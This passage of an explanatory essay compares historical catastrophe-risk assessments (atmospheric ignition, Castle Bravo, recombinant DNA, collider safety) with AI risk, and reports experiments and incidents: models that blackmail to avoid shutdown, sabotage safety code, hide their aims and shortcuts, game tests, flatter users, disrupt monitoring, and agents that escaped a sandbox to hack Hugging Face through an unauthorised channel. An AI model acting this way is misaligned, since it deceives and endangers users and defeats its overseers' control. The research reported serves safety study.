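The three still could not rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Everyone who checked it during the war belonged to the same secret project. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the oceans had about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do now, igniting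 them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

The episode is famous for a probability that does not appear in LA-602. It comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Later writers have misreported the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on supervising AI, gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

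Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. In 1976 Bethe wrote that igniting the atmosphere was not a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". But Time reported that shortly after the war he had told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely".

A safety factor alone doesn't give a probability. A factor of 1.6 means the gains would have to be 60% higher, relative to the losses, for the reaction to spread. The chance of that depends on how wrong the physicists could have been, which they didn't estimate.

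### Castle Bravo

Eight years later the physicists at Los Alamos made an error larger than that margin when they predicted the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

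The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. A neutron that hits lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes as "oft reported" the explanation that the designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. Fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7 too. The exact reason for the miscalculation remains classified, according to the National Security Archive.

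Radioactive debris from the Castle Bravo nuclear test fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, and Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 received too much radiation. One of the boat's 23 crew died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the navy had drawn for secrecy rather than safety. After the test, the military made the area ten times larger.

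Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, classify Bravo as a failure of the model, not the theory. The designers understood nuclear physics but left an important reaction out of their description of the bomb. They also made a best estimate, whereas LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger. Exaggeration protects against getting a number wrong, at least if the error is smaller than the margin, but not against leaving something out, so the possibility of a more complicated way of burning was the weakest part of the ignition study.

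### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

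About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. With almost no data on the danger, they ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each rank to a level of containment. They did not try to calculate a probability. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They thought some experiments should not go ahead at all.

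In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. Scientists then tested the danger directly, and in one set of experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began to loosen the rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research.

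The fear was probably a false alarm for most of the restricted experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it, and the rules held back some work on cancer viruses for years. But the full pause lasted only about seven months, and researchers then studied whether the danger was real. Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping options open supports a similar approach.

The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants. The participants left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and nearly everyone judging the danger wanted to do the research.

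### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek, while trying to calm fears that RHIC would create black holes, mentioned that it might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but reporters wrote about it.

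Brookhaven then had four physicists review the danger, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists Wilczek among them. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay.

The main evidence came from cosmic rays, which are particles from space. Many have more energy than any collider can provide, yet they have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. However, a strangelet that a cosmic ray made on the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass straight through, while one from a collider could be almost at rest. Dar and colleagues addressed this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up in new stars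 and destroy them. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so they put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described how strangelets with unfortunate properties could escape all these limits. In a revised version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists acknowledged this possibility and said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Kent did not dispute the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist.

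Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is poor evidence of safety. They used the Earth's age instead. If physics often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. The original argument was flawed, but its conclusion was right, and correcting the flaw made the argument stronger.

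Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a three-layered safety argument, which Ord and colleagues praise, for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. First, several theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if black holes didn't evaporate, those that cosmic rays make would probably keep an electric charge and matter would stop them, so the Earth would already have trapped some and survived. Third, if black holes were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Mangano worked at CERN, whose outside scientific advisers reviewed the safety case. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and has done no harm.

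Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. Odds that low require more certainty than anyone can have in a physics argument.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that a stated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

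P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the stated risk times the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if so. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

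The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the risk would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were Mangano's 1 in 10⁴⁰.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often people make mistakes in other careful work.

| Kind of error | How common |
|---|---|
| Retracted papers in a large biomedical database | 0.006% |
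| Estimated retractions if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use that contain errors | 88% |

These rates differ by a factor of over 10,000. Many of the errors, such as rounding mistakes, would not change a conclusion, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Another way to estimate the chance of a mistake is to count the steps in the argument. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times their bound on the risk.

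The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. A reasonable starting point is the risk one would have assumed before reading the argument. For strangelets that might be very low, since several unlikely things all have to be true. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the second term would be only one in a trillion and the stated risk would stand. The formula shows that a tiny stated risk can't be assumed to be accurate, but it doesn't give a better estimate.

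Ord and colleagues worked out what someone would have to believe to call the risk from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) acceptable. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought that the physicists needed a separate argument to justify confidence that it was this low, and had not given one.

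One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that the risks of dropping it and not dropping it cancel, as in Greaves's roadside case. The risks of running a collider and leaving it off don't cancel, because there is a proposed way for the collisions to do harm and no matching one for leaving the machine off.

A better response is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still one in 1,000, the risk of a disaster through flawed arguments falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The layers of the LHC safety argument work this way, but imperfectly, because they all depend on some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues also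 recommend having a separate team look for flaws in the assessment.

### Whether AI allows such a calculation

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that estimating risk from AI differs only in degree from estimating it in ordinary engineering. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and people who manage risks often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgments. This is a good reason not to ignore a danger for lack of a precise number, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

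The ignition and collider studies had two advantages that AI risk assessments lack. Physics limited how readily nitrogen nuclei could react, so LA-602 could use worst-case assumptions and still give a useful answer. No settled theory of AI provides a similar limit on, for example, how much damage a model of a given size could do or how likely training is to give it a dangerous goal. The collider physicists also had evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions that had caused no disaster. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record, and earlier models are only a weak guide to new ones.

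Engels, Tegmark and colleagues propose to measure the risk by experiment instead. They call the probability that powerful AI will escape human control the Compton constant, after the Compton story, which they describe as apocryphal. They note that experts disagree enormously about its value. Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Dario Amodei has put it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the likely outcome.

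Engels and colleagues ran games in which one AI model tried to get past another that was guarding against it. In one game, the first model hid malicious code in a program and the guard looked for it. They measured how success changed with general ability, using a rating system borrowed from chess, and extrapolated to an AI 400 points stronger than its guard. They also allowed supervision in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The estimated chance that the guards would succeed was 51.7% in a debate game, where guessing gives 50%. It was 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company.

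They also consider what happens if society faces the same risk again and again. If p is the Compton constant and a new test of control comes every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With one test a year, a 1% risk per test gives an even chance of losing control within 69 years, and a 10% risk gives an even chance within seven. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that the tests are independent.

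The failure rates in these games are not estimates of the Compton constant, because Engels and colleagues instructed one model to act as the opponent and so did not measure how likely a real system is to try to escape. If the guards would fail 90.6% of the time but only 5% of systems would ever try, the risk would be about 4.5% per system. In the escape game, a third model also decided whether the attempt had worked. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one and present the method as a first step that needs more realistic tests.

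The name is also misleading because the chance of losing control of AI can change. It depends on how developers train the AI, what they connect it to and how closely they watch it. Whether a bomb can ignite the atmosphere depends on physical properties of nitrogen that stay the same whatever anyone calculates. Publishing an estimate of the AI risk could also change the risk, as with the predictions Merton described. A high estimate, for example, might lead companies to slow down.

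When a stated risk is as high as Amodei's, allowing for errors in the argument can raise or lower it. Suppose there is an even chance that the reasoning behind a 10% estimate is wrong. If the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is 5.5%, and if it would be 30%, the overall risk is 20%. The formula changes the estimate more when a developer claims that a system is very safe. If the developer puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe if so, the overall risk is about one in 1,000.

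No developer has yet made a complete argument of this kind for a powerful AI system that might be working against it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed a structure for one, based on controls meant to hold even if the AI tries to defeat them, but that nobody has demonstrated it. Better controls would help even without a reliable risk estimate, much as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria did in the 1970s, because they reduce the risk that remains if the developer's argument is wrong. In the last example, controls that cut that risk from 1% to 0.1% would bring the total down to about one in 10,000, while a tenfold cut in the developer's own one-in-a-million estimate would lower the original total by less than 0.1%.

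## Experiments in which training changed AI systems in unplanned ways

No settled theory predicts what a training step will do to an AI model, but developers can try the step and see. They also have better comparison groups than Robert Kehoe had in his research on lead. A researcher can train two identical copies of a model on data that differ in one respect, then ask both the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in the data caused the difference in the answers. This removes most of the difficulty Merton saw in showing that an action had a particular effect. Researchers can also test their foresight directly by comparing what a step did with what they expected.

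Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model to write in its house style and expect the rest of the model's behaviour to stay much the same.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked it about other subjects, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). On eight questions that Betley's team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful aims its developers did not want. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

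Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither had the effect. The teaching examples are the more revealing comparison because that code had security holes too. The model that showed the effect seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a trusting user insecure code without saying so.

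Researchers still disagree about how these changes happen. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned to imitate. Others think the model infers an intention from the examples, or that the cause lies in the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that the explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

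Removing harmful examples from the training data would not fully prevent emergent misalignment. Wrong medical or financial advice can cause it, but examples that look harmless individually, such as statements of artistic taste or toilet humour, can too.

### How much depends on the model

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment. They tested every model before and after on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

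shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r₁ is how often it did so afterwards. A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved half of the way to the worst possible score. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability tests (percentage points) |
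|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Model size, shown in each name in billions of parameters, does not explain the differences. The two newest models changed least, possibly because of better safety training. But Qwen3.8-27B may also have changed little because it has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left a large part of it untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since it also became worse at ordinary tasks, and a model that gets more facts wrong can look less honest.

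Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that began this research, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions across these models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A team that had started with these models and asked only those questions would probably have found nothing and stopped investigating. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, at least one of the other behaviours differed by more than 0.20. A developer who relies on one overall score can therefore miss a large change.

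These averages don't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, because Domingues and colleagues chose datasets that cause the effect. The European Environment Agency's collection of harmful technologies has the same limitation. The comparison groups are a little more informative. For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. That is reassuring, but if one ordinary dataset in ten had a serious side effect, a random sample of twelve would still contain none 28% of the time.

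Some evidence suggests that developers could predict part of the harm before fine-tuning a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The prediction method presumably has to be learned from models that have already become misaligned, so it may not work for new kinds of side effects.

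### Cheating on training tasks

Developers rarely set out to train a model to write insecure code, but they often reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on the effects of such rewards. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model several ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's training programme in which those cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before any test ran and reported success.

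The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. When it was given code for AI safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When it was asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. Models that had not learned to cheat almost never did these things.

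One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated as much as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with the code for teaching, training on the same act did less harm to the model's other behaviour when the context made the act innocent.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because they lack access to Claude and Anthropic's training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers trained four open-weight models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. For comparison, they trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed.

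When the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. Misbehaviour beyond cheating remained modest, and averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across several tests in the four runs with the worst examples.

Golechha and colleagues also taught the models about the loopholes through 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and research papers, and left the loopholes out of the instructions. The Olmo models learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows the four runs in which a model learned to cheat. The runs for each model differed only in their random starting conditions.

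| Run | Average misbehaviour | Framed a colleague | Tried to disrupt monitoring | Misaligned on Betley's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from a single test, whose results varied widely between training runs of the same model. A developer who measured 39% after one run could easily measure 65% after the next. The increase is also less certain for Olmo 7B than for Olmo 32B, because the comparison version of the 7B model drifted towards misbehaviour too.

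Two further results differ from Anthropic's. Reading about the loopholes made two of the four models misbehave more even before they had cheated, an effect Anthropic did not see. Some of the misbehavior that seems to result from cheating may therefore come from reading the documents about loopholes. When Golechha and colleagues told a model that cheating was acceptable, the results were unclear.

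For comparison, they also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code. Its average misbehaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, with little change on Betley's questions.

It is therefore reasonably clear that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but nobody can predict how much a new model will show. The rates in these experiments don't transfer to ordinary training, because both teams deliberately left loopholes open and told the models about them. Developers normally try to close loopholes, but they miss some, and Bengio thinks this happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

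### Traits hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and they can first check the text for objectionable content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that checking may not be enough. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and threw away any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on the numbers. When the student was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, it chose the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction did not have this effect. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning, and found that numbers could also pass on emergent misalignment.

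The effect generally depended on the teacher and student starting as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves such a student closer to the teacher or at least no further away. This helps explain why the subject of the text matters so little. The proof does not show how far the student will move, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a particular dataset is a concern.

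Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends heavily on the training method and the model. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Using 10,000 number lists per dataset, they passed on a liking for several animals to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. The effect was usually strongest with a medium-sized add-on. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1, another open-weight model.

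The model's standing instructions mattered just as much. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favourite animals and similar topics. After training with instructions that opened by identifying it as ChatGPT, it mentioned them in up to 97.9% of answers under the same instructions. The same trained model mentioned them in 0.9% of answers when the instructions identified it as Qwen.

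Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, which makes it a smaller worry for developers who train whole models. But their results also show how a test could miss a side effect completely if the developer tested the model under one set of instructions and customers used it under another. Their explanation may not apply to the original experiments, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

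### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

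Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features are a fair measure of how much the model cheated, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. By the end there would be 126 shortcuts, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only 10%, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. Someone who had counted only suspicious words would have thought that cheating had more than halved, when it had risen by a quarter.

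In a similar run where the scoring ignored the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty was the cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

This run is the best evidence that such effects arise in ordinary development, because nobody designed it to produce them. But it was a single small run that did not contribute to any released model, so it doesn't show how common these accidents are.

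Golechha and colleagues came across something similar. When they increased a common training setting that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, two Olmo models more often cheated while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. They made only two such comparisons, so they treat the link as tentative.

### Training that improved behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model used tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had read in its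 first stage of training, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
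| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice involved no tools and put the user, not the AI, in the difficult position. But the result depended on how carefully the researchers prepared the examples. In the last step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

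In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to training conversations in which the model never needed tools, its behaviour on the blackmail test and similar tests improved faster. They had not expected such a small change to matter so much.

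Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests raised the model's scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour on a separate, wider audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues call the direct approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

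The favourable results also have limits. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that worked best. They used their own company's models and largely its own tests. They say they do not fully understand why the methods work and have no systematic evidence on whether they will keep working as models become more capable.

Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less optimistic seven months later. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since a few methods can generalize well while most do not. But developers can therefore err in two opposite ways, by expecting a narrow change to stay narrow when it spreads, as with insecure code, or by expecting broad improvement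 from training that fixes only the cases it covers.

The second error matters for decisions like OpenAI's choice to rely on training alone with GPT-5.6. Good results on tests that resemble the training only weakly support such a decision. Kutasov and colleagues kept some tests far from anything in the training data, which is a better check, though it can only cover situations that somebody has thought to test.

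## Unintended effects seen in AI systems in use

Some effects of an AI system first appear when people use it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of how it had missed the problem.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memories of earlier conversations and recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. If so, the harm came from the changes interacting, and testing them one at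 a time could not have revealed it.

The model paid compliments, but it also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them.

Researchers had warned about this kind of training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so a model that learns from their preferences can learn to flatter. OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the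 update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

Asking users what they like is a poor way to detect flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A larger trial of the GPT-4o update that used the same ratings would probably have strengthened OpenAI's mistaken belief that the update was an improvement.

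OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem from users' reactions and its own monitoring, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many of them could have used the flattering version. OpenAI did not estimate how many it harmed. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment and did not include a comparison like the one researchers made between secure and insecure code.

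### Long conversations with vulnerable people

Flattery that merely annoys most people can be dangerous for someone in a crisis. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had left them "spiraling". These cases involved no single faulty release that could be withdrawn, and what the chatbot caused is much harder to establish.

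One of the most detailed court records is the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed in August 2025. Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. Citing conversations they found on his phone after his death, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months, and that OpenAI's automatic checks flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, replying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. Each side selected from the record to make its case, and it is impossible to tell from the record what would have happened without the chatbot.

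OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to direct people in crisis to professional help. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer.

Standard tests can easily miss such a weakness. In a 2025 study in the journal *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered all the questions that clinicians considered least risky and none of the riskiest, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. Each question was asked separately, so the study could not detect a failure that develops over months of conversation.

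People had foreseen the general danger long before. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, reported in 1976 that even brief exposure to it could induce delusional thinking in normal people. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that modern chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He based this warning on how realistic the conversations felt, and had no documented cases yet.

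In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures include people in distress whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will reach many of them. OpenAI's data are compatible with ChatGPT making matters better for 2% of the 1.2 million (24,000 people) and worse for 1% (12,000), but also with the reverse.

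Correction took months. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in October it reported that, by its own measure, a newer model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in these situations. It had tried to retire GPT-4o in August, but many users objected, some because they had grown attached to it. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days and removed it from ChatGPT only in February 2026. Some users' attachment to the model was one of its effects, and it made the model harder to withdraw.

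### Models that broke into other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. It reduced their usual restrictions and ran them as agents in an environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised.

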